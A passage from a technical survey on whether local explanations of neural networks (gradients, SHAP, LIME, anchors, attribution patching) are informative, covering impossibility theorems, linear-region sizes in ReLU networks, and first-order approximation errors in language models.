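The proof changes a function only where there are no sample points. For any finite sample, let g be the function in F_predict that fits the labels best. With probability 1, no sample point equals x0, so some small ball around x0 contains no sample points. The proof replaces g with f inside a ball of half that radius and joins the two functions smoothly in the rest of the original ball. The new function has f's gradient at x0 and g's values at every sample point. It belongs to F_explain and fits the labels exactly as well as g, so the two complexities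 are equal.

The same result holds for polynomials of unlimited degree. It even holds for functions that stay within a fixed distance ε of some linear function, however small ε is, because a tiny ripple can set the gradient at one point.

ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, but the same alteration works on them and takes four extra units. In the two-feature network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6), write t = x2 − 0.5 and add

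5·[ −ReLU(t + 2e) + 2·ReLU(t + e) − 2·ReLU(t − e) + ReLU(t − 2e) ], with e = 0.0005.

This term is a zigzag that is zero outside a strip 0.002 wide, and it changes the output by at most 0.0025 anywhere. The prediction at (0.5, 0.5) is still 0.6, but the gradient at that point changes from (0.2, 0) to (0.2, 5). As a result, x2 now ranks first, with the wrong sign for larger changes.

The zigzag's slope is 5 however narrow the strip is, so limiting the gradient's length doesn't prevent the alteration. Günther and colleagues confirm that such a limit alone leaves gradients uninformative. The class must also limit how fast the gradient can change.

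### Bounded curvature

Proposition 6 applies to functions whose gradient has length at most α everywhere and satisfies ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ β·‖x − y‖ for all x and y. The second condition is the one behind the Taylor bound. Over this class of functions, the gradient is always informative.

Suppose the gradient at x0 isn't zero. By the Taylor bound, every function in F_explain rises above f(x0) in a narrow cone that starts at x0 and points along the gradient, as long as the cone is short enough for the slope to outweigh the curvature. With positive probability, all n sample points fall in this cone and every coin gives −1. Every function g in F_explain then fits the labels poorly, because it increases where lower values would fit better. F_predict also contains the mirror image of each g, 2f(x0) − g, which decreases in the cone and fits better. On other samples, F_explain never does better than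 F_predict, so the complexity of F_explain is strictly lower. If the gradient is zero, a similar argument compares flat functions with sloping ones.

The proposition holds for every finite β, so it doesn't establish that the gradient is useful. To measure the gain with R₁ in a simple case, let x be a single feature spread evenly over [0, 1], let α = 1, and suppose that the gradient at x0 = 0.5 is zero. With the prediction alone, R₁ is 0.25.

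| Curvature limit β | R₁ after seeing the gradient |
|---|---|
| 0 (linear functions) | 0 |
| 1 | 0.042 |
| 10 | 0.203 |
| 100 | 0.245 |
| 1,000 | 0.2495 |

With β = 100, the gradient removes about 2% of the uncertainty and still counts as informative. Günther and colleagues say that the next step is to measure the amount of information, and that nobody yet knows which values of β allow practically useful explanations. They also point to image classifiers that reach high accuracy with low curvature, so a model with a small β can still be accurate.

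No finite β applies to a ReLU network with a hinge in the relevant region. The paper does prove that gradients are informative for piecewise linear functions if the recipient knows in advance where the pieces lie, but in a ReLU network the pieces depend on the weights, which the recipient usually doesn't have.

### Explanations attested over a region

Instead of restricting F, the provider can add information to the explanation. In Proposition 9, the provider reports the gradient at x0, a radius r and a number δ, and guarantees that ‖∇f(x) − ∇f(y)‖ ≤ δ·‖x − y‖ for all x and y within r of x0. This explanation is informative over all differentiable functions whose gradients have length at most α, while the gradient alone is not. The proof uses the event that every sample point falls within r of x0, which has positive probability. The functions in F_explain have limited curvature in this ball,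 and the cone argument applies again.

This is a demanding promise for a ReLU network, because the provider can only make it for balls that contain no hinge. The proposition also assumes that the provider's values of r and δ are correct. Proving this for a trained network is a separate problem, which certified bounds on gradients address.

Anchors, if-then rules meant to preserve a prediction, follow the same pattern. Over decision trees of unlimited depth, an anchor is uninformative if it holds for only part of the box of inputs it covers, because a deep tree can confine the exceptions to tiny leaves. But if it holds throughout a box of positive probability, it is informative, because no tree consistent with it can assign the opposite label inside the box.

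A sufficient explanation resembles a perfect anchor, but it fixes its features at exact values. If at least one of those features is continuous, the inputs that share the values form a slice with no volume, which a random sample practically never hits. The criterion for informativeness only counts what a recipient can infer about inputs drawn from the data distribution. If the model could be any differentiable function, even a proved explanation of this kind is therefore uninformative, although it determines the class at infinitely many inputs. Sufficient explanations are more informative by this criterion if the features are discrete, or if the proof lets the fixed features vary within small intervals.

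### Complete and linear attribution methods

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) study a more specific task. A user sees the attribution scores at x and must decide which of two behaviours the model shows when feature j moves by up to δ, for example whether the output rises or falls.

Their theorem covers methods with two properties, both of which refer to a baseline distribution of inputs:

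- A method is complete if its scores add up to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

Integrated gradients has both properties under mild smoothness conditions. So does SHAP, which scores a feature by the average effect of adding it to every subset of the other features.

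The two-feature network is a sum of single-feature functions, so these properties fix its scores. With a baseline spread evenly over the unit square, every complete and linear method explains the prediction at (0.5, 0.5) by giving x1 a score of 0 and x2 a score of +0.16. Yet for changes of up to 0.1 the output depends on x1 alone, and no increase in x2 raises it. The score for x2 is positive because 0.5 avoids the penalty on higher values of x2, and x1 scores 0 because 0.5 is its baseline average.

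The scores thus depend on the model's behavior far from the input. If the slope above x2 = 0.6 changes from −2 to s, the score for x2 becomes −0.08·s. Choosing s can give x2 any score without changing the network's output within 0.1 of the input.

The general proof uses this freedom. It assumes that the baseline puts some probability outside the neighbourhood of interest. It also assumes that, for each local behaviour in question, the model class contains the functions that behave that way near x and consist of two linear pieces elsewhere. Large enough ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption because they can reproduce any piecewise linear function exactly. The proof then takes one model that rises near x and another that falls, and chooses their outer slopes so that feature j gets the same score in both. Setting every other feature's score to zero makes the two explanations identical,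 so no rule based only on the explanation can tell the models apart.

Bilodeau and colleagues state the result in terms of a test. Its specificity is the lowest probability of a correct verdict among models with the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the lowest among models with the second. For any test based on complete and linear scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin flip meets this bound exactly. The bound describes the worst case, so it doesn't imply that the scores are right only half the time on the models people actually train. In Han and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem, the failure occurs in some neighbourhood, possibly a distant one, whereas here it occurs in the neighbourhood the user asked about.

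The paper also gives an average-case result for a very small class, f(x) = a·xⁿ − x with a drawn from a standard Gaussian. At x = 1, for suitable baselines centred on zero, a complete and linear score differs in sign from the derivative for more than a quarter of the models. So errors also occur outside contrived functions, though their frequency depends on the class and the baseline.

### Whether the theorem reaches gradients and LIME

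Neither the raw gradient nor LIME is complete, so the random-guessing theorem doesn't apply to them. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a sufficiently small δ, a test based on the gradient can perfectly separate models that respond strongly to a feature from those that respond weakly.

The proposition is worded as if one δ worked for the whole class, but its proof chooses δ after fixing the model. No single δ works for all differentiable functions. For any δ, one function can be constant while another is flat up to δ/2 and then climbs steeply, and both have a gradient of zero at x. If all models in the class share a curvature limit β, one δ does work. By the Taylor bound, any δ up to ε/(2β) is small enough to separate changes above δε from changes below δε/2. Read this way, the proposition agrees with Günther and colleagues, whose Propositions 4 and 6 also depend on whether the class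 has a common β.

It is less clear whether these results apply to LIME. Günther and colleagues treat LIME as an approximation to the raw gradient and expect their results to extend to gradients smoothed over small neighbourhoods. But LIME's default neighbourhood is wide, so changing the function in a tiny ball around x0 barely changes its coefficients. Günther and colleagues' proof for SHAP on deep decision trees is more relevant. They place every sample point in a tiny leaf, then adjust the tree elsewhere to restore the averages that SHAP depends on. LIME's coefficients also depend on averages of the output, so a similar argument looks feasible, but the paper doesn't contain one.

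Fokkema et al. (2023) prove a different impossibility, with LIME and SmoothGrad among their counterexamples. They show that in general no single attribution method can be both recourse sensitive, meaning that its explanations point a person towards a change that would improve the decision, and robust, meaning that its explanations don't change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. The two properties conflict where the useful direction switches. If one applicant should raise a feature and a very similar one should lower it, an explanation that changes gradually has to pass through a point where it indicates neither change.

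These limits apply to people who receive scores, but someone who can query the model can test for an effect directly. If the output can't change faster than a known rate L, a large effect can't be confined to a very narrow spike, so random queries near x will find it with a probability that approaches 1 as their number grows. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that, if L = 1, about 20,000 evaluations suffice to detect a 1% change in output from 5% changes in ten features, with no false alarms and over 90% sensitivity. The number of evaluations needed grows exponentially with the number of features that may change together.

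### Auditing explanations from a random sample

People outside a company often can't choose which inputs to give its model. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) considers an auditor who receives n random data points with the model's decisions and explanations for them, as a group of job applicants might by pooling their letters. Each explanation consists of a region around the input and a simple classifier that is supposed to match the model there. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations are bad, meaning that the simple classifier disagrees with the model on more than a chosen share of the data in its region.

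To check an explanation, the auditor needs other data points in its region. Let λ be the smallest probability that any region contains. A region of probability λ catches nλ points on average, so checking it takes on the order of 1/λ points. The auditor might hope to get by with fewer by pooling weak evidence from many regions. The lower bound shows that pooling can fail. For any auditor and almost any continuous data distribution, there are a classifier and an explainer for which the estimate is wrong with probability at least 1/3 unless n exceeds roughly

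c / (ε · λ^(1 − c′ε)),

where ε is the error the auditor tolerates and c and c′ are constants. The proof draws the classifier at random from a family in which fewer than about 1/ε points per region carry no information about which member was drawn. This is the growth rate for a hard case, not a sample size for a particular audit. The hard case is quite plain, though, with boxes as regions and a constant prediction in each. A matching procedure checks the explanations of one half of the data against the other half and succeeds with a number of points that also grows like 1/λ.

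In high dimensions, the region where a linear explanation is accurate can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place the data on three concentric spheres, with the middle one in a different class from the other two. For any ball around a point on the outer sphere, either every linear classifier errs on at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most a fraction 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that fraction is less than one in a billion. Because the example is built to be curved, it proves that accurate linear explanations can require regions this small, but not that they do for trained networks.

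The theorem depends on the auditor's limited access. An auditor who can query the model can generate points inside a region, and the number needed to estimate the error there doesn't depend on λ. The estimate then applies to the generated points, which may not resemble real data. A gradient map doesn't specify a region, so the auditor has no definite claim to check. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg add that passing an audit would be necessary for trust but not sufficient, since an explanation can match the model locally and still mislead.

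### From classes of functions to a trained network

All these theorems describe what follows from a function's belonging to a class. Günther and colleagues' criterion depends much more on F, the recipient's prior knowledge, than on f, the function being explained, although their title refers to simple functions. For example, a linear model's gradient is uninformative if the recipient knows only that the model is differentiable. The informal conjecture behind the paper, that a function with useful explanations everywhere must be simple, remains unproved for individual functions. Günther and colleagues defend their focus on classes by analogy with learning theory, where results about classes are also easier to prove than results about single functions.

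If we know that a model was trained by gradient descent on photographs, we know more about it than that it is differentiable. Training may produce only networks whose slopes change little over small distances. The relevant class of models would then be much smaller, and gradients could be quite informative. None of the papers characterises that class, and Bilodeau and colleagues say explicitly that their theory doesn't rule out that the structure created by training could help.

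The results apply most directly to recipients without access to the weights, such as applicants and outside auditors. Günther and colleagues say that their results also hold for a developer debugging her own model. But a developer who has the weights already knows the function, so F contains only that function and every explanation is trivial by definition, even one that helps her find a bug. The criterion measures new information about the function, not whether an explanation makes known information easier to use.

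Günther and colleagues answer the objection that a local explanation should only account for one decision, and that nobody should use it to reconstruct the model. They reply that the practical methods all probe the function at other inputs, so an explanation also constrains the function there, and that one can't judge an explanation method formally while treating each explanation in isolation. They also argue that collecting more explanations doesn't help if each one is uninformative. This is easy to see for gradients, since one can alter the function separately around each point, but it isn't true of explanations in general, because two constraints that each leave a class's complexity unchanged can lower it in combination.

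Günther and colleagues also consider Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act, which establishes a right to an explanation. They find it hard to imagine that current local methods could be appropriate under the Act unless the developer also asserts that the model is simple or that the explanation is locally stable, though they acknowledge that the interpretation of such laws is still under debate. Their theorems support the claim that a recipient with no further knowledge can't infer the model's behaviour at other inputs, but whether Article 86 requires an explanation to permit that inference is a legal question.

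Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets and computed explanations for 20 test inputs. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range to see whether raising it increased the output and whether the output was sensitive to it. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting these results in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the tabular tasks, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

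They conjecture that the tabular networks were simple enough for a gradient to describe them over that range, which would fit Proposition 6. The image results are harder to interpret, partly because each feature was a single pixel, which may hardly affect the output. The version of LIME they used also fitted at least 784 weights, one per pixel, from only 100 samples. The experiment didn't measure how much the networks' slopes changed near the inputs, so it can't establish whether non-linearity caused the failures.

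## How linear trained networks are around real inputs

With a ReLU network's weights, one can calculate how far an input can move in any direction before the slope may change. This distance is tiny in the small trained networks for which researchers have published it. Neighbouring linear regions may still have similar slopes, so one also has to measure how much the slope changes as the input moves. Today's large language models have no linear regions, because attention and smooth activation functions make the output curve everywhere. Researchers test local linearity in these models by comparing first-order estimates with the actual effect of a change.

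### The distance to the nearest wall

Let z(x) be the weighted sum that a hidden unit computes at the input x before it applies the ReLU. As long as no unit in an earlier layer changes state, z is linear in the input:

z(x + δ) = z(x) + ∇z(x)·δ.

The unit switches on or off where this expression reaches zero. The shortest way there runs parallel to ∇z(x), and a step of length t in that direction changes z by t·‖∇z(x)‖. The unit's wall therefore lies at a distance of |z(x)|/‖∇z(x)‖. The input leaves its linear region as soon as any unit switches, so the largest ball around x that fits inside the region has the radius

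r(x) = min over all hidden units of |z(x)| / ‖∇z(x)‖.

For a unit in a later layer, the expression for z stops being valid once an earlier unit switches, so its calculated wall may be in the wrong place. The minimum is still correct, because no unit switches before the input reaches the nearest calculated wall, so every expression is exact up to that point. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) prove the formula in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, and Hanin and Rolnick (2019) also use it in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*.

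In the two-feature network f = 0.5 + 0.2·ReLU(x1) − 2·ReLU(x2 − 0.6), z has a gradient of length 1 for both hidden units, so the distance to each unit's wall is |z|. At (0.5, 0.5), z is 0.5 for ReLU(x1) and −0.1 for ReLU(x2 − 0.6), so the walls are 0.5 and 0.1 away. The radius is the smaller of these, 0.1, which matches the gap between x2 = 0.5 and the wall at x2 = 0.6.

The radius is a lower bound on the distance at which the network stops being linear, so a small radius doesn't prove that the network is non-linear nearby. The region may extend much further in other directions, and the network may stay linear across the nearest boundary, since two adjoining regions can have exactly the same slope.

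The radius also depends on how one measures a change. If every pixel may change by up to t at once, z can change by t times the sum of the absolute values of the entries of ∇z, so this sum replaces ‖∇z‖ in the denominator. For an image with 784 pixels, the sum can be up to 28 times ‖∇z‖, so the permitted change per pixel can be as small as 1/28 of the Euclidean radius.

### Region sizes in trained networks

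Lee and colleagues trained a four-layer fully connected ReLU network on MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and reached 98% accuracy. Each of the 10,000 test images lay in a different linear region. The median radius of these regions was 0.0006, and the largest was only 0.0091.

They also calculated how far the most sensitive pixel in each image can change, on its own, before the image leaves the region. The median was 0.0053. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as they usually do for this dataset, one grey level is about 0.0039. Changing that pixel by two grey levels therefore takes the median image out of its region, so a gradient explanation of this network is exact only for changes too small to see.

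Hanin and Rolnick studied how such distances depend on the size of the network. Networks with close to the exponential maximum number of regions are fragile. One known construction produces a sawtooth with 2ⁿ teeth from 3n + 4 units, but a little random noise on its weights destroys most of the teeth. For randomly initialised networks, Hanin and Rolnick prove that the average number of linear pieces along a line segment is proportional to the number of units times the segment's length. This is because a typical unit's sum z doesn't oscillate much along the line, so it crosses zero only a few times. Each unit then adds a roughly constant number of walls, whatever layer it is in.

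The theorem suggests, but doesn't prove, that training won't change this much, so they measured it. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST to test accuracies between 95% and 98% and counted the linear pieces along lines through the origin and a training image. The count stayed close to the number of hidden units throughout training. The average distance from an input to the nearest wall stayed between about 0.4/n and 1.5/n, where n is the number of hidden units. That range is for random inputs with the same mean and variance as the training data, and the results for real images were similar. For 1,000 hidden units, the range is 0.0004 to 0.0015, in line with Lee and colleagues' median.

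The distance grew early in training and then shrank. Hanin and Rolnick suggest that a network may first learn general patterns and later divide the space more finely to fit individual images, though they call this speculation.

The tests covered only small fully connected networks. If the rule carries over to larger ones, linear regions shrink as networks grow, and in a network with a million hidden neurons the nearest region boundary would be about a millionth of a unit away from a typical input. A gradient could then be informative over a useful distance only if many neighbouring regions have similar slopes.

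### When many walls cause little bending

The number of linear pieces does not determine how much their slopes differ. Consider a function of one feature between 0 and 1 that has 1,000 pieces of equal length. Its slope is 1 on the first piece and increases by 0.0001 at each of the 999 hinges. Extrapolating from the first piece to the far end predicts a rise of 1, while the actual rise is about 1.05, so the linear approximation is off by only about 5%. In the two-feature network, a single boundary between pieces can make the same kind of extrapolation wrong by 0.8.

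In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) studied how similar an untrained network's slopes are at different inputs. For their simplest networks, which have one input and 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, they computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient looks like a random walk. Each wall between linear regions changes the slope by a small random amount, so nearby inputs have similar slopes. With 24 layers, the gradient looks like white noise, and the slope at one grid point barely helps predict the slope at the next.

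A ReLU network's gradient is a sum of contributions from its active paths, meaning those on which every unit is on. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input switches on half the units in a layer and that a quarter of the units are on for both of any two inputs. Half the units that are on for one input are then also on for the other, so over L layers the two inputs share only 1/2^L of their active paths. With random weights, the contributions of different paths are uncorrelated, so the correlation between the two gradients is also 1/2^L. For 24 layers, this is about one in 17 million.

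Residual networks have skip connections that carry a layer's input past the layer unchanged, and every input uses these paths. In the simplest version, each layer multiplies the correlation between slopes at different inputs by (1 + 1/2)/(1 + 1) = 3/4 instead of 1/2, so the correlation still shrinks exponentially with depth. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread, slows the decline to about 1/√L, where L is the number of layers. If the network also shrinks what each layer adds to a tenth of its size, the model predicts a correlation of 0.7 even with 100 layers. Two networks of the same depth can therefore differ greatly in how well the slope at one input predicts the slope at another.

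These results apply to random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the shattering. The 1/2^L theorem also assumes that only a quarter of the units are on for both inputs. Two images only a few walls apart share nearly all their on/off states, so the theorem doesn't determine how fast the slope changes near an image.

### Slopes along a line

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, measured the slopes of trained networks directly. Their method, ExactLine, finds every point on a straight line between two inputs at which the network's slope can change. For a ReLU network, it works as follows:

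1. Start with the two end points of the line.
2. Compute a layer's weighted sums at the end points. Because this operation is linear, the sums at every other point on the segment lie on the straight line between them.
3. For each unit, check whether its sum changes sign. If it goes from q at one end to r at the other, it crosses zero at the fraction −q/(r − q) of the segment.
4. Cut the segment at all these crossings, apply the ReLU and repeat for the next layer within each smaller segment.

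On the line from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, 1) in the two-feature network, the sum x1 stays at 0.5, so it never crosses zero. The sum x2 − 0.6 goes from −0.1 to 0.4 and crosses zero 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 of the way along the line, at the wall x2 = 0.6. ExactLine therefore returns two pieces.

The number of pieces could grow exponentially with the number of ReLU layers, but most units never switch along a given line. ExactLine often takes a few seconds on networks with over 60,000 units, and its answer covers every point on the line, unlike a sample. On a network that advises aircraft how to avoid collisions, it found a stretch where the network recommends a strong left turn inside a longer stretch of weak left turns. Evenly spaced samples along the same line had missed the strong left turn.

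Sotoudeh and Thakur applied ExactLine to three convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Along the line from an all-black image to a photograph, the networks had on average about 2,600, 3,600 and 14,100 linear pieces. (These averages leave out images that needed more than 1,000 samples in a related test.) Integrated gradients averages the gradient along this line, and since the gradient is constant on each piece, ExactLine can compute the average exactly. In practice, people approximate it by taking the gradient at evenly spaced points, adding points until the scores sum to roughly the right total. For the three networks, this approximation was off by 25%, 24% and 45%. If the gradient were the same everywhere on the line, a single point would give the exact answer, so errors of this size are evidence that the gradient varies considerably.

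Far fewer samples than pieces were enough to estimate the average well, though. About 140, 150 and 270 samples brought the error below 5%, and summing with the trapezoidal rule instead reduced these numbers to about 90, 90 and 220. This doesn't show that the networks are close to linear, because an average can be easy to estimate even where the slopes vary widely.

A line from a black image to a photograph is much longer than the changes a gradient explanation usually covers. Sotoudeh and Thakur also examined short lines from test images to adversarial examples, which are slightly altered images that the network classifies differently. They created these examples with the fast gradient sign method, which changes every pixel by the same small amount in whichever direction the gradient indicates will increase the loss. According to one influential hypothesis, such images exist because networks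 are too linear. If so, the gradient at the original image would remain accurate all the way to the altered one.

The lines crossed many linear pieces. The pieces might still have had similar gradients, so Sotoudeh and Thakur compared the gradient at the original image with the gradient on each piece, weighting the differences by the pieces' lengths. The average relative error was above 250%. A few images with very small original gradients can dominate such an average, so the figure doesn't describe a typical image. But it is direct evidence that the gradient at an image can be a poor guide to the effect of even a small change.

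On CIFAR-10, lines towards adversarial examples had 1.78 times as many pieces per unit of distance as lines in random directions, and on MNIST 1.36 times as many (medians). The networks may therefore be closer to linear for random noise than for changes chosen to flip the class. This matters for C-LIME and SmoothGrad, which sample random noise and would rarely try an adversarial direction.

### Training networks to be more linear

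Lee and colleagues changed the training itself to obtain larger linear regions. The radius grows if every unit has a large |z| and a small ‖∇z‖. Maximising the radius directly is difficult, because at each input it depends only on the unit that is closest to switching. Their method, called ROLL (robust local linearity), therefore adds a penalty to the usual training loss for every hidden unit:

‖∇z‖² + C·max(0, 1 − |z|).

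The squared gradient penalises units whose sums change quickly with the input, and the other term penalises units whose sums are within 1 of zero. C sets the balance between them. The threshold of 1 is a convention, because one can scale up a unit's incoming weights and scale down its outgoing weights without changing the function the network computes.

| Training on MNIST | Accuracy | Regions containing the 10,000 test images | Median radius | Largest radius |
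|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 98% | 10,000 | 0.0006 | 0.0091 |
| ROLL | 98% | 9,986 | 0.0092 | 0.107 |
| ROLL with larger C | 97% | 8,523 | 0.0297 | 0.4345 |

At equal accuracy, ROLL increased the median radius about fifteenfold. With accuracy one percentage point lower, the increase was about fiftyfold, but some regions then contained similar-looking digits of different classes, such as a 1 and a 7. An approximate version of the penalty, which uses only three randomly chosen pixels at each step, made training take a little more than twice as long as usual. On a recurrent network that identifies speakers, ROLL raised the median radius from about 0.00006 to 0.0002 at equal accuracy.

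The radii are still small in absolute terms. At the median of 0.0092, changing every pixel by 0.0004, about a tenth of a grey level, can move the input out of the region.

Calculating the radius took too much computation for a larger network, so Lee and colleagues tested the gradients directly on an 18-layer ResNet they trained on Caltech-256, a collection of photographs in 256 classes. They changed each pixel by up to 8/256, or about 0.03, and added up the absolute differences between the gradient at the altured image and the gradient at the original. For 1,024 test images, they recorded the average difference over 8,000 random changes and the largest difference that a search algorithm could find. In this test, "locally linear" means that the gradient stays similar within this range of changes, even if they move the image across many boundaries between linear regions.

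ROLL lowered the median of the average difference from 777 to 732 and the median of the largest difference from 1,118 to 1,047, both by about 6%. It helped more on the worst images, where the largest difference fell from 5,474 to 3,883. Accuracy was practically the same. These improvements are much smaller than those on MNIST. They are also hard to interpret, because the differences are absolute and ROLL penalises large gradients inside the network. Making the network's gradients smaller overall also shrinks the differences between them, without bringing the network any closer to linear relative to its slope.

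At the altered images with the largest gradient differences, the predicted class had changed for only 42 of the 1,024 images in the standard network and 40 in the ROLL network. So the gradient can change considerably while the predicted class stays the same.

Training for robustness can make a network more linear as a side effect. DiffAI uses abstract interpretation to bound the network's outputs over a whole set of altered images and trains on the worst case within the bounds. PGD training instead searches for altered images that increase the loss and trains on those. Sotoudeh and Thakur counted linear pieces per unit of distance in networks trained with each method:

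| Direction of the line | Standard relative to DiffAI | Standard relative to PGD |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, adversarial | 3.05 | 0.88 |
| MNIST, random | 2.50 | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 3.37 | 1.48 |
| CIFAR-10, random | 3.43 | 1.51 |

The median number of pieces was about three times as high for the standard networks as for the DiffAI networks on both datasets. PGD training reduced the number by about a third on CIFAR-10, but on MNIST the PGD networks had more pieces than the standard ones, so robust training doesn't reliably reduce the number of pieces. Sotoudeh and Thakur leave open whether having fewer pieces makes a network robust, robustness leads to fewer pieces, or a third factor causes both. The number of pieces also doesn't show how much the slope changes at each boundary between pieces.

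### An exact linear map at a single input

The networks in these studies are small by current standards, and the largest is the 18-layer ResNet. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) makes a claim about language models that sounds much stronger. For a given text, Golden constructs a linear map that reproduces the model's output with a relative error of around one in a million at standard numerical precision. He demonstrates this on models from six families, including Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, with up to 70 billion parameters.

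The construction relies on the fact that many operations in these models multiply the input by a factor that depends on the input. The activation function Swish, for example, is x·s(x), where s is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. Golden computes s at the actual input and then treats it as a constant. He does the same with the attention weights and with the scaling factor in the normalisation layers. The result is a linear function of the input, and because the models he uses have no added constants in their linear layers, this function reproduces the output.

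The frozen map is exact at the input but doesn't predict how the output changes when the input does. At x = 1, Swish and its frozen version 0.731·x both return 0.731. If x rises to 1.1, Swish increases by 0.094. The frozen version predicts an increase of only 0.073, whereas the ordinary derivative predicts 0.093. Similarly, writing x² as x·x and freezing one factor at 3 gives 3·x, which returns the correct value of 9 at x = 3 but has a slope of 3 instead of 6.

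Golden acknowledges that the frozen map is accurate only at the input for which he computed it, not in the neighbourhood, because the model is strongly non-linear. He also shows that the ordinary matrix of derivatives doesn't reproduce the output. The paper's later title, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, drops the word "locally". The factors that Golden freezes in a transformer change with every change of input, whereas a ReLU network's on/off states stay fixed throughout a linear region. His result lets us break down one output into contributions from the input words, but it isn't evidence for the kind of local linearity that gradient explanations require.

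### Testing first-order estimates inside language models

More direct evidence comes from research that tries to identify which internal components of a language model produce a particular answer. In activation patching, researchers run the model on two similar prompts, copy the activation of one component from one run into the other and measure how much the output changes. This requires a separate run for every component. Attribution patching saves time by estimating all the effects from a single gradient calculation:

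estimated effect = ∇M(a)·δ, true effect = M(a + δ) − M(a).

Here a is the component's activation, δ is the difference between its activations in the two runs, and M is the output score. The approximation is the same first-order Taylor expansion that underlies gradient explanations, applied to an internal activation instead of the input. Activation patching measures the true effect, so comparing the two gives the approximation's error. "Locally linear" means that the output changes at a nearly constant rate as the activation moves from a to a + δ. The comparison tests only one direction and one size of change, not a whole neighbourhood.

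In an early comparison, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, plotted estimated against true effects for connections between components and found an R² of only 0.27. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, so the estimates were about twice as large as the true effects overall. For one connection with an extreme estimate, they changed the activation gradually and found that the output changed quickly at first, which is the only part the gradient measures, and then levelled off.

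Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ran a much broader test on models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. For the five components with the largest true effects, they divided the average error of the estimated effects by the range of the true effects. In the name task, the model must complete a sentence with the right person's name; in the factual task, it must complete a statement of fact; and in the number task, it must choose a number greater than a given one.

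| Model | Name task | Factual task | Number task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | 18% | – | 44% |
| Pythia-410M | 22% | 69% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 15% | 42% | – |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17% | 52% | 7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 53% | 20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | – | 61% | – |

The error depends more on the task than on the size of the model. Every model in the factual column has an error above 40%, while the error on the name task is between 15% and 22% for every model tested, from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B. A single number for how linear a model is would therefore hide most of the variation. The tasks also change their prompts in different ways, since the name task swaps one name for another and the other two replace a word with a random one.

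Adding the second-order Taylor term, ½·δᵀHδ, where H is the matrix of second derivatives, reduces the error when the curvature is moderate. For Llama-3.1-8B on the name task, the error fell from 20% to 8%, and to 4% when Zhang and Wang divided the change into five smaller steps. For Pythia-410M on the same task, a single second-order step increased the error from 22% to 47%, because the change was too large for the expansion.

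On the factual task, no correction helped much. The true effect equals the average slope along the path times the change, by the fundamental theorem of calculus. But averaging the slope over ten points only reduced the error from 52% to 41% for Gemma-2-2B and from 69% to 64% for Pythia-410M. Either the slope changes abruptly between those points, or part of the measured error has another cause.

The linear approximation preserved the ranking of components better than the sizes of their effects. On the name task in GPT-2, attribution patching identified 95% of the 20 most important attention heads (the components that move information between words). But it underestimated the effect of one known head by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th instead of 7th. A gradient explanation can therefore get most of a ranking right and still miss an important component.

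### Where the curvature comes from

LayerNorm, a step that rescales activations by their spread, was one suspected cause of attribution patching's errors. Neel Nanda, who introduced attribution patching, had described LayerNorm as a particularly difficult non-linearity. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compares GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm. Attribution patching was no more accurate on the version without it, so LayerNorm can't be the main cause of the errors in GPT-2 Small.

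Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to how the rest of the network responds to a change, rather than to the shape of the activation function at the patched unit. Across three model families, the curvature of the output was 2 to 66 times that of the unit's own activation function, and the two curvatures were almost uncorrelated (0.04). One therefore can't tell from the unit alone whether a gradient is reliable.

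They propose a reliability score, the size of the second-order term divided by the size of the first-order estimate. If it is close to 1, curvature could cancel the estimated effect or double it. In Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89% of the estimates with errors above 50%, but only 36% of the flagged estimates had errors that large. The score uses derivatives at a single point, so it can't detect curvature that begins further along the path.

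Attention can produce such a bend. A model computes a score for each earlier word and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1. According to *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), a small attention weight α becomes large only after its score changes by about log(1/α), which is about 6.9 for a weight of 0.001. The gradient at the start is close to zero, so attribution patching assigns almost no importance to a score that could redirect the model's attention if it changed enough. The gradient misses x2 in the two-feature network for the same reason.

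*Whose Effect Is It?* notes that the field still hasn't settled whether the first-order approximation is adequate, and it offers a partial answer. Where the authors read out the model's answer, gradients taken halfway between the two activations gave estimates close to the true effect. For a function with constant curvature, the slope at the midpoint gives the exact difference between the two ends, so this result suggests that curvature is fairly constant in that setting. The factual task in Zhang and Wang's experiments evidently behaves differently.

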